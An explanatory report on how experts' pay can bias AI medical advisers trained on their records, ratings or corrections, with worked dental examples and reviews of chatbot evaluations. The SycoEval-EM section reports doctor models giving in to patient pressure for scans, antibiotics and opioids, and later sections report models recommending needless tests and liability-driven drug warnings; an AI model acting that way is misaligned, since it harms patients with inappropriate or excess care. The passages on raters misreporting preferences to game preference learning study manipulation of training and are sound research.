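The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American insurers, estimated in a study that AI-assisted coding had helped add $942 million to its members' costs through 2025 (reported in Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). The association traced about 70% of this to secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery (reported in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). Software can detect some of these diagnoses from a single laboratory value. The association found no evidence that the patients' care had changed to match.

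The American Hospital Association rejects the accusation. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes more intensive coding to an older and sicker population, new coding rules, better accuracy and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital. The association also accuses insurers of exaggerating their own members' illnesses to get higher payments from Medicare. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, reports that the companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system, not AI.

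Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake. A rise in coded illness without a change in treatment is hard to attribute to sicker patients, because they would normally need more care. More accurate coding could explain it, since a hospital might now record mild anaemia that it used to ignore. The insurers' figures don't distinguish legitimate additions from exaggeration.

The change affects a model that learns from the records even if every new code is correct. A diagnosis of anaemia in 2025 may describe a milder case than the same diagnosis in 2022. A model that predicts illness would find more of it, while one that copies treatment might learn to do less for anaemia, because the records now include many mild cases that nobody treated. Payment for extra diagnoses can therefore push a model towards undertreatment as well as overtreatment.

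### What text and hired experts carry

Published text contains more of what experts think they should do. A model that repeated the official guidelines would have given better advice than many of the dentists in the Zurich study or the doctors in the Beijing studies.

However, incentives also influence text. Clinics advertise online, and patients describe the treatments that paid experts sold them. Guidelines also leave doubtful cases to the expert's judgment, and a fee changes the advice most in those cases. If a chatbot handles them by relying on accounts of what dentists usually do, its advice can reflect the influence of pay even if it was never trained on dental records.

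Experts who write example answers for an AI company no longer earn a fee that depends on their advice, but they keep their habits. In the earlier comparison of three dentists, grading at an hourly rate corrected the advice of two, but the third still overrated fillings. A model trained on an equal number of such answers from each dentist would recommend the unneeded filling 42% of the time, compared with 73% if it learned from their records.

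Hiring more experienced dentists might not help. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but also more biased towards their own field. Consistent answers give an algorithm fewer chances to learn that an alternative works better.

### An estimate of the inherited bias

If a model samples its answers, its inherited bias is roughly the share of relevant training data that comes from experts who gained from the treatment, multiplied by the effect of that gain on their advice. The field studies measured that effect for patients who didn't need the treatment. It was about 16 percentage points for fillings in Zurich, 36 for triglyceride drugs prescribed to insured patients in Beijing, and 52 for antibiotics there.

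The shares in the table are assumptions. The first row describes a model trained mainly on records from practices where experts earn more by treating. The second describes a general chatbot trained mostly on text. The low estimates combine the smallest share with the Zurich effect, the middle ones use the effect for triglyceride drugs, and the high ones combine the largest share with the effect for antibiotics.

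| Model | Assumed share from experts who gained | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly on practice records | 50%, 70% or 90% | 8 points | 25 points | 47 points |
| General chatbot | 5%, 15% or 30% | 1 point | 5 points | 16 points |

Under the middle assumptions, the model trained on records would recommend the treatment to an extra 25 of every 100 patients who didn't need it, and the chatbot would recommend it to an extra 5. Either figure could be zero, as it was for uninsured patients in the triglyceride study. A model built from one specialist's records, like the doctor agents on Alipay, could have a share of 100% if that specialist gained from the treatment.

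The estimates change completely if the model always gives the most common answer. With a 70% share, the pooled records would show unneeded antibiotics for 48% of patients and unneeded triglyceride drugs for 53%. The model would prescribe the antibiotics to nobody (an inherited bias of zero) and the triglyceride drugs to everybody (a bias of 100 points), even though pay had a larger effect on the antibiotics. At a 75% share, it would prescribe both to everybody.

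The most important unknown is the share of training data that consists of advice given under conflicted incentives. Counting documents wouldn't settle it, because a small set of records used late in training can influence a chatbot more than its size suggests. The calculation also assumes that pay had no effect on the rest of the data. If years of paid practice shaped what experts believe and write, the estimates would be too low. On the other hand, the researchers chose treatments they had reason to think experts oversold, so the average effect across all advice may be smaller than 16 points. It is also not known how much of the bias survives the later stages of a chatbot's training.

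## What a model absorbs when it learns experts' preferences

The later stages of a chatbot's training usually include preference learning. If pay influenced the experts' judgments, preference learning can turn advice experts often give into advice the chatbot always gives.

### How the fee enters the score

Suppose the software company collects fee-earning dentists' choices between filling a tooth and waiting. The patients had early decay that didn't need a filling, but the dentists chose to fill the tooth 73% of the time.

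Engineers often use the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices into scores, as do Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model gives every answer a score, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance.

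Only the difference between the scores matters, so we can set the score for waiting to zero and call the score for filling r. Training looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of the choices favour the filling, the average penalty is

−p log σ(r) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(r)).

This is the penalty from imitation learning with σ(r) in place of q, so it is lowest when σ(r) = p. The dentists chose the filling with probability σ(b + λm), which gives

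r = b + λm = −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1.

The filling is worth −1 to the patient, but its score is +1. For a patient who needs the filling, the score is 4 instead of 2. Collecting more choices makes the estimate of +1 more precise without moving it closer to −1.

A payment that doesn't depend on the advice, such as the £11.39 for the examination, has no such effect because it adds the same amount to both options.

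### Copying and maximising

A model that copies these dentists recommends the unneeded filling 73% of the time. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer recommends the filling every time, because its score of +1 is above zero.

| Source of the choices | Copier, filling not needed | Copier, filling needed | Maximiser, filling not needed | Maximiser, filling needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
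| Salaried dentists | 27% | 88% | Never fills | Always fills |
| Dentists paid by the filling | 73% | 98% | Always fills | Always fills |

Maximising removes the dentists' random mistakes but makes the effect of the fee permanent. If half the patients need a filling, a maximiser trained on salaried dentists' choices is always right, while a copier is right 81% of the time. When both are trained on the choices of dentists who earn the fee, the maximiser is right 50% of the time and the copier 63%.

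With two options, maximising the score means giving the experts' most common answer, which the previous section covered. Whether an imitator always gives that answer is a setting someone can change after training, whereas preference learning trains the model to give it.

With more options, the margin can do more harm. Suppose the dentist could also offer a crown, which is worth −3 to this patient and has a margin of 10. Its score is −3 + 5 = +2, so the maximiser always recommends the crown, the worst of the three options for the patient.

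### When a penalty for straying helps

Engineers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from the model they started with. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write out a common method that adjusts the chatbot directly to people's comparisons and includes such a limit. A number β sets its strength. For two answers, the best solution is

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + r / β,

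where the log-odds is the number that σ turns into a probability. With r = +1, the chance of recommending the unneeded filling becomes:

| Original model's rate | Strong penalty (β = 5) | Moderate penalty (β = 1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 31% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 73% | 77% | 88% | Over 99% |

The penalty keeps the rate low only if it is strong and the original model already gave good advice. If the original model learned from paid dentists' records, its 73% already includes the effect of the fee, and preference learning adds that effect a second time.

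A strong penalty also limits how much better judges can improve the model. If the company replaced the paid dentists' choices with those of salaried dentists, r would be −1, but with β = 5, the original rate of 73% would fall only to 69%.

### Why choices alone can't reveal the fee

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an expert's goals, but it cannot separate the patient's benefit, b, from the weighted fee, λm, using the expert's choices alone. The choices determine only the sum b + λm, and many pairs of values have the same sum.

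| Possible explanation for a score of +1 | b | λm |
|---|---|---|
| The filling does harm, and the dentist responds to the fee | −1 | +2 |
| The filling does good, and the dentist ignores money | +1 | 0 |
| The filling does a lot of good, but the dentist dislikes drilling | +3 | −2 |

All three explanations predict that the dentist recommends a filling 73% of the time. A good adviser would tell the patient to wait if the first explanation is correct, and would recommend the filling if either of the other two is.

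Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They split behaviour into a reward, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

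Their appendix gives an example from poker. Alice stays in the game against Bob with a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want to win money and think Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to stay in.

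Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Applied to the dentist, three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The dentist wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The dentist wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
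- The dentist wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the dentist's behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify how large each of the dentist's biases is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it. They do show that every explanation has an opposite of about the same length, with both the goals and the planning reversed. For example, a dentist who wants to help patients but makes some mistakes behaves just like one who wants to harm patients but plans so badly that he usually helps them.

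This result allows implausible planners, such as a dentist who always fails on purpose. The formula σ(b + λm) already excludes that dentist by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because behaviour alone can't justify them, and they point out that people must share some of them to judge one another's motives. But the formula doesn't determine whether a filling is harmful and sold for a fee or useful and recommended honestly. Both explanations are plausible, and in the running example a company that assumes its experts are honest will pick the wrong one.

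### What wrong assumptions do to the inferred goal

Most inverse reinforcement learning programs avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the expert pursues the goal well. One common assumption is that the expert always takes the best action. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the expert takes better actions more often. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in these assumptions a program can tolerate.

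A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best action if the expert takes that action more often than any other. When waiting is best, the program learns this from the salaried dentist, who advises waiting in 73% of those cases, but reaches the wrong conclusion from the paid dentist, who advises it in only 27%.

In the field studies, about 30% of practice owners in Zurich recommended the unneeded filling, so a program trained on their choices would still recommend that this patient wait. But in Beijing, 63% of the students received antibiotics and 64% of the insured patients received the triglyceride drug, so a program trained on those doctors' choices would always recommend prescribing them.

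Ranking all the possible courses of action correctly is harder, and Skalse and Abate show that to do it, the program can be wrong only about how erratic the expert is. A more erratic dentist has the effect of multiplying b by a smaller positive number, which can't turn −1 into +1, whereas a fee can because it adds to b.

The ranking matters when a clinic has time for only some of its patients. If the margin is the same for everyone, the patient who needs a filling still scores three points more than the one who doesn't, and gets treated first. But in Lu's study the doctors seemed to respond to the gain only when the patient was insured. If the dentist likewise gains only from insured patients, an insured patient with b = −1 scores +1 and an uninsured patient with b = 0.5 scores 0.5, so the clinic would give the unneeded filling first.

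A program that assumes experts always take the best action cannot treat any of their choices as mistakes. If dentists recommended filling to some patients and waiting to other, identical patients, the program would have to treat the two options as equally good.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the errors can become. Their measure of distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when both rank every course of action the same way, to 1. If the program is even slightly wrong about how much the expert discounts the future, or about what the expert's actions lead to, the distance can reach 0.5, which they consider very large. Both assumptions matter for early decay, because the value of a filling depends on how fast the decay would spread and on how much the dentist cares about a toothache five years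 from now.

Small changes in behaviour can also cause large errors. A filling gets a positive score if the dentist fills 51% of similar teeth, but a negative score if the dentist fills 49%. These are worst cases, though, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the goals a program considers might exclude some of them.

### What would break the tie

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews ways to reduce the ambiguity in inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues showed that observing people in several environments can reduce it. Chan and colleagues found that more accurate models of human behaviour reduce the error in the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

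The dental company could use salaried practices as a second environment. The learned score is +1 from the choices of dentists who earn a fee for fillings and −1 from the choices of salaried dentists. If the salaried dentists judge teeth equally well and gain nothing either way, the patient's benefit is −1, and the fee adds the 2 points that bring the score to +1. This comparison fails if fee-paid work attracts dentists who are keener on fillings, or if salaried dentists have their own reasons to avoid drilling. A later section develops another comparison, which uses changes in pay for the same dentists.

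Independent examinations could provide b directly. In Zurich, four reference dentists agreed that the patient should wait. A company that had such examinations for some of its patients could measure how far the paid dentists' choices depart from them. It could then apply the same correction to other patients, if it assumed that the fee affects the advice those patients get equally. The reference dentists would also have to be free of the paid dentists' mistaken beliefs.

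### Experts who bring their habits to grading

So far, the judges have been dentists who earned the fee. An AI company usually pays its raters, the people who compare or grade answers, for their time, so the fee influences their judgments only through the habits and beliefs they formed in paid practice.

The three dentists from the earlier comparison were also paid by the hour to grade answers. Only one of them overrated fillings, and on average they favoured the unneeded filling 42% of the time. A reward model fitted to their grades gives the filling a score of about −0.3, so a model that maximises this score never recommends it. If two of the three overrated fillings, the average would be 58%, the score would be +0.3 and the model would always recommend the filling. Maximising the score therefore works better than copying the raters when most of them are sound.

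It is uncertain how often habits formed under a financial incentive persist when the incentive is absent. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians learn their style of practice from the organisation they work in. It predicts that a doctor will treat two similar patients identically even if one patient's insurer pays for each service and the other's pays for results. The paper gives no data for this, and the Beijing experiments count against a strong version of it, because doctors there prescribed far fewer antibiotics when a student said they would buy them elsewhere. But those students made the loss of income obvious, whereas a doctor may not notice which contract covers a patient.

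### Raters who gain from the finished model

Some raters care about what the finished model will recommend. For instance, each doctor agent on Alipay learns from the team of the specialist it represents, and that specialist could gain if the agent sends more patients to their clinic. Such a rater has a reason to grade dishonestly even if nobody pays for a particular answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters, adapted here to dentistry. One rater cares only about how thorough the treatment is, and the other only about how cheap it is. Answer A scores 0.5 for each quality. Answer B scores 0.75 for thoroughness and 0 for cheapness. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike cheapness as much as they like thoroughness, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0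 instead of 0.5.

One dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises the raters' total satisfaction. A method can prevent this by never rewarding dishonesty, but with k raters, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible result in the worst case. This limit comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

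Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept that raters will have a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median, and uses a cautious estimate where there is little data. Under further assumptions about the available answers, its results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

But the method is designed to satisfy the raters, so honest raters report their own preferences. If all the raters earn the fee, they can all honestly score the filling +1, and the median is also +1. The median protects against this conflict of interest only when a minority of raters have it.

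Hao and Duan study raters who want as much influence as possible over many rounds. They prove that averaging the grades does not identify the most accurate rater, no matter how long training lasts. Their alternative reduces each rater's weight after every round, with larger reductions for raters whose grades were further from what customers turned out to prefer. In their model, this makes honesty the best strategy. They tested the method in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

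For credence goods, this method can give more weight to the worse rater. Suppose customers always prefer the unneeded filling because it reassures them. One rater gives the filling a 73% chance of being the better answer, and a sounder rater gives it 27%. If both start with equal weight, and each round cuts a rater's weight by a fraction equal to half that rater's squared error, the rater who favours the filling has about 15 times as much weight as the other after ten rounds.

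### Clients who approve of too much care

Many chatbots also learn from their users' ratings, and patients rarely find out that a filling was unnecessary. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 patients to wait, and ten of them later have pain and rate the advice badly. It advises another 100 to get fillings they don't need, and none of them complain. A reward model trained on these ratings then scores fillings higher than waiting, even if waiting was better for the group.

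These ratings work like the liability rule in the garage game, which penalized failed repairs but not excessive ones. Users also often rate an answer before acting on it, so the rating may reflect only how reassuring the answer was.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, tested whether AI doctors give in when a patient asks for care that guidelines advise against. An AI model played patients who wanted a CT scan for a low-risk headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for new back pain. Nineteen models, including the one that played the patients, played the doctor. Their prompts contained the relevant guideline and instructions to follow it and be empathetic. Each patient pressured the doctor for ten exchanges, for example by describing their fears or citing supposed research.

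| Request | Conversations in which the doctor model gave in |
|---|---|
| CT scan for headache | 44.0% |
| Antibiotics for sinusitis | 37.9% |
| Opioids for back pain | 27.2% |

The results come from 1,425 conversations classified by three AI judges. Two physicians checked 95 of them and almost always agreed with the judges about whether the doctor model had given in.

Results varied much more between models than between requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. GPT-5 refused all the requests for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of those for scans. The patient's tactic made little difference.

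Peng and colleagues suggest that models gave in most often over scans because the harm is less obvious than with opioids. That would fit the effect we expect from client approval, since patients are least likely to object to harm they can't see. They also suggest that training on human feedback may encourage models to give in, but they didn't test this. They didn't run the same cases without pressure, so we can't tell from the figures how often the models would have offered this care unprompted. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier.

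An error that comes from clients' approval isn't inherited incentive bias, because nobody paid the clients to want more treatment. Experts' pay can still contribute indirectly. If doctors who profit from antibiotics prescribe them for every cold, patients learn to expect them, and may then rate a chatbot poorly for advising rest.

### Learning from clinicians' corrections

Singh and colleagues propose learning from overrides, cases where a clinician rejects or changes an AI system's recommendation. Each override reveals a preference for one action over another, and the clinician's choice affects a real patient. The proposal comes from a company, Altitude, which has not yet reported results.

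The main example is a patient with heart failure. The system recommends that a primary-care clinician start the patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. The clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The reason may be financial, because under fee-for-service the referral creates more visits to bill for. Or the clinician may never have started a patient on this drug and may not feel confident doing so.

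Singh and colleagues deal with lack of skill by giving more weight to clinicians who seem more capable in the relevant field. In one of their examples, 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation because they lack the skill to carry it out, and a simple reward model learns that the recommendation is bad. If the other 15 accept it, the weighting corrects the error only when each skilled clinician has more than 2.3 times the weight of each unskilled one.

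The method estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well the current reward model predicts their choices, so it can underrate skilled clinicians. If most of the data come from dentists who are paid per treatment, the reward model will tend to predict fillings. A salaried dentist who usually advises waiting then gets a low skill estimate, and their choices count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would reject a reward model whose preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes for patients. But a needless filling rarely makes a patient's health measurably worse, so a reward model that favours needless fillings could pass this check unless the outcomes include cost.

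To deal with pay, they make the reward depend on the contract, so the same action can score differently under different payment schemes. This separates clinicians in the data by how they are paid, but the score under each contract is still b + λm. The company would also need to know which contract makes m zero or makes it follow the patient's benefit.

Singh and colleagues recommend collecting the data where insurers pay for results. We can test this and other payment schemes in the running example. Suppose a fixed sum per patient gives the dentist a margin of −5 on every filling, because fillings now use time and materials but bring in no income. Suppose also that a bonus for healthy teeth gives a margin of 4 on a needed filling and zero on an unneeded one.

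| Payment scheme | Score when the filling isn't needed | Score when it is needed | What a maximiser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per filling | +1 | +4 | Filling both |
| Salary | −1 | +2 | Filling only the tooth that needs it |
| Fixed sum per patient | −3.5 | −0.5 | Filling neither |
| Bonus for healthy teeth | −1 | +4 | Filling only the tooth that needs it |

Changing the payment scheme removes the maximiser's error only if the new margin is small or follows the patient's benefit. Paying a fixed sum reverses the bias, so the maximiser no longer recommends fillings to patients who need them. A copier trained under the fixed sum would recommend a needed filling only 38% of the time.

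Real bonuses track the patient's benefit less closely than the bonus in the table does. Singh and colleagues' preferred example is ACCESS, a payment model from the US agency that runs Medicare. It pays clinics when a patient's blood pressure, blood sugar or another measure reaches a target within a year. This rewards effective treatment, and treating early saves the clinic work later in the year. But the clinic gains most from treating patients who are close to the target, and earns little by helping someone who will improve but still miss it. A model that learned from clinicians' choices under ACCESS might recommend drugs too readily for patients just short of the target and neglect the sickest.

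Singh and colleagues describe how undertreatment could become permanent. A hypothetical organisation that is paid for results has taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians reject the system's referrals, so it learns to suggest fewer of them. Once it stops suggesting referrals, clinicians have nothing to override, and the low override rate looks like success. Singh and colleagues suggest detecting this by checking the system against guidelines and occasionally bringing back recommendations it has stopped making.

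## Whether AI advisers over-recommend, and whether pay explains it

In most evaluations, AI models recommend more medical tests and visits than patients need. The results for drugs are mixed. No experiment has varied the pay of the experts a model learned from, so the evidence about pay is indirect. That evidence depends on whether models over-recommend the things that used to earn doctors money.

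### A chatbot as the doctor

*Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested ERNIE Bot, a popular chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, much as other researchers audit doctors. Two trained testers played patients with asthma or unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can come before a heart attack. They opened with a complaint and gave scripted answers to the chatbot's questions. The testers covered all 64 combinations of the patient's age, sex, wealth, insurance, home and official place of registration. They ran each combination three times for each illness, for a total of 384 consultations held between December 2023 and April 2024.

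ERNIE Bot named the right illness in 77.3% of the consultations and recommended a correct drug in 94.3%. But it recommended at least one unneeded test in 91.9% and at least one inappropriate drug in 57.8%. On average, it recommended three tests and four drugs per consultation.

In February 2025, the researchers used the same two illnesses to compare primary-care doctors in the Chinese city of Luohe with two other models. Each column of the table covers 40 consultations.

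| | Doctors | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 25% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct drug | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Tests per consultation | 2.78 | 3.65 | 4.93 |
| At least one unneeded test | 35% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Drugs per consultation | 0.65 | 5.50 | 5.92 |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20% | 67.5% | 60% |

The doctors recommended less unnecessary care, but they also missed most of the illnesses and rarely prescribed a drug that would help. Their rate of inappropriate prescriptions was low partly because they prescribed few drugs at all.

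However, Si and colleagues found that the share of listed tests and drugs that were unneeded was similar for doctors and models. This is compatible with the table's results for drugs. The doctors gave an inappropriate drug in 20% of consultations and prescribed 0.65 drugs on average, so at least 31% of their drugs were inappropriate. If the same share of GPT-4o's drugs were inappropriate, its average list would contain 1.7 of them. Its patients would then hear about far more drugs they shouldn't take, even though the model was no less accurate per drug.

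The models recommended unneeded tests for nearly every patient. GPT-4o did so in 92.5% of consultations, so at least a quarter of its tests were unneeded. The doctors ordered unneeded tests in 35% of consultations, so for a similar share of their tests to be unneeded, they must have ordered about two each time.

A larger experiment, *Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians*, compared GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with doctors on the same two illnesses in 248 consultations in Henan, the province that includes Luohe. In an analysis that excluded some consultations to check whether their order affected the results, GPT-4o was 43 percentage points more likely than the doctors to recommend an unneeded test and 47 points more likely to recommend an inappropriate drug. The gaps for DeepSeek R1 were 48 and 39 points.

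These gaps depend on which doctors the models are compared with. The Henan doctors ordered an unneeded test in 33% of consultations, but doctors in a nationwide sample did so in only 6%. The gaps also depend on the definition of an unneeded test. For angina, the researchers' list of recommended tests has five entries, including an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage. If every other test counted as unneeded, a heart ultrasound would have counted against a model, though some cardiologists might want one.

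### Richer patients get more

ERNIE Bot recommended more care to patients who said they were well off. It recommended an average of 4.45 drugs and 3.26 tests to them, compared with 3.73 drugs and 2.93 tests to poorer patients. It also recommended slightly more drugs to patients with the more generous employee insurance than to those with the basic scheme. The testers described the same symptoms whatever the patient's wealth, so the medical need was the same.

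In Lu's study in Beijing, doctors who stood to profit prescribed more unneeded drugs to insured patients but not to uninsured ones. A model that learned from such doctors could repeat the pattern even with no financial incentive.

However, a considerate doctor on a salary might also leave out an optional drug to save a poor patient money, and a model could learn that habit instead. The link between wealth and overtreatment also varies by place. In Zurich, dentists recommended fewer unneeded fillings to patients who looked rich. Si and colleagues' result shows that ERNIE Bot responds to something other than medical need, but it is weak evidence that doctors' pay is the cause.

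### Triage without a list

A chatbot that writes long answers has many chances to include something unneeded. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Sense and Sensitivity* by asking yes-or-no questions. They asked whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient needed to see someone in person, and whether the case called for a test, scan or referral.

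Their benchmark contains 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, drawn from online questions to doctors, cancer messages, medical exams and other sources. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations. For each original case they annotated, the researchers treated the majority view of three physicians as correct. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B the same questions.

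GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians, who averaged 90.5%. But most of the models were more likely than the physicians to send patients to a clinic or order tests when the majority thought this unnecessary. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B were exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unneeded care than several other models on the question about managing at home, but it made more harmful errors in some versions of the cases. On the other two questions, DeepSeek-R1-32B often made harmful errors as well as recommending unneeded care.

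The models also reacted more than physicians did to how a patient wrote. GPT-4o's triage accuracy fell by 10 points on messages it had rewritten to sound more emotional or colloquial. Even in cases where rewording left the physicians' majority view unchanged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. If anxious patients write more dramatically, they may receive more unneeded care from a model than from a doctor.

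The physicians in this study had nothing to gain from sending an imaginary patient for a scan, and no reason to fear a lawsuit. In this they resemble the dentists in the running example who grade answers at an hourly rate. A model would recommend more care than these physicians if it had copied doctors' everyday practice, including the effects of fees and fear of blame, or if its developers had made it cautious. The comparison can't distinguish these two causes. It also seems to favour the physicians slightly, because each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answer.

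Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers are training models to be helpful and harmless, and testing medical models on factual questions, without asking them to weigh the costs of extra care against its benefits. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of weighing in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman was at high or low risk of diabetes. They also told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse.

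Under decision theory, if a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag anyone with more than a 1 in 21 chance of diabetes, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case, it should flag only people with more than a 20 in 21 chance, or about 95%. The researchers tried three wordings with each model. The answers responded correctly to changes in the severity of both errors in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The models were fairly small and from older generations, but the result makes it plausible that some models order too many tests because they weigh the harms of errors badly.

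### Newer models

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Studies from September 2026 include much stronger models and report more favorable results, but they mainly measure other things.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) evaluates 31 models on whole clinical tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but scored 49.8% for completing the required steps with the tools available. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% and 39.3% on the same measures. Leaving out necessary steps is closer to undertreatment than to overtreatment, but a model can make both mistakes by ordering the wrong test in place of the right one.

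*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares models with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. For the choice of tests and other diagnostic steps, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT 80.5 and the physicians 66.9. For initial treatment, they scored 86.6, 73.2 and 61.2, respectively. These combined quality scores don't separate unnecessary care from omitted care, and graders who value thoroughness may forgive an extra test. If the graders did penalize waste, though, a model that ordered needless tests for nearly every patient would probably not score so well.

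The newest evidence on the balance between drugs and tests comes from a hospital experiment that also examined GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### A chatbot before the appointment

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment in a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, the hospital's system randomly chose half of the bookings and sent those patients a link to a chatbot, where they could describe their symptoms and ask questions before the visit. The comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. Another 62 doctors saw only patients without chatbot access, which let the researchers check whether the 117 doctors changed how they treated their other patients. They found no sign of this.

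The chatbot brought up tests and drugs far more often than patients did, and it said very different things about the two, as the table shows.

| Topic | Recommended without a caution | Included a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| General medication | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |

Patients who had access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test ordered (the average was 23%). Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. If receiving the link had no effect by itself, using the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 points and raised the chance of a test by about 16. Savings on drugs roughly offset the extra spending on tests, so the average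 bill didn't change detectably.

The effects were larger among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that the chatbot worked mainly by changing what patients asked for. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomized trial in which an AI model advised clinicians instead of patients. The trial found no clear difference in prescribing, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Clinicians fully followed the model's advice in only about a fifth of 1,000 sampled cases where it had raised a serious alert.

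Chen and colleagues don't claim that the changes in Sichuan made patients better off. Chinese doctors have long overprescribed antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. The same uncertainty applies to the extra tests.

### Why copying doctors doesn't explain the warnings

A model that copied doctors who profit from drugs would be too keen on drugs, but the Sichuan chatbot had the opposite tendency.

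This hospital's doctors no longer had that incentive, because their pay didn't depend on drug sales and the hospital sold drugs without a mark-up. But the hospital still charged a fee for each service, so tests brought in revenue. One might therefore suspect that the chatbot had copied doctors in hospitals like this one, who gain from tests but not from drugs.

The doctors' decisions make this unlikely. They prescribed a drug in 87% of visits and ordered a test in 23%. We calculate from the study's figures that about 57% of the chatbot's replies recommended a test and about 37% recommended a general medication, usually with a warning. A chatbot that closely imitated the doctors would have recommended drugs more often than tests. The incentives after the reform might have contributed to the frequent test recommendations, but they don't explain the warnings about drugs.

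Chen and colleagues also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models from American and Chinese companies. When these models mentioned a test, all six recommended it without a caution at least 92% of the time, and they did so far less often for drugs. If Chinese hospital fees were the main cause, models trained largely on English text should have shown a weaker preference for tests.

### Is it the developers' liability?

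Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers protecting themselves. A company may face a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, but the patient or the insurer pays for a needless scan. They point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, and advise against giving definitive medical advice.

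They also argue that if the warnings simply reflected the medical evidence, models would give them at similar rates. The share of drug mentions without any caution ranged from 10% to 56% across the models, so something about how companies build their models must affect the strength of the warnings.

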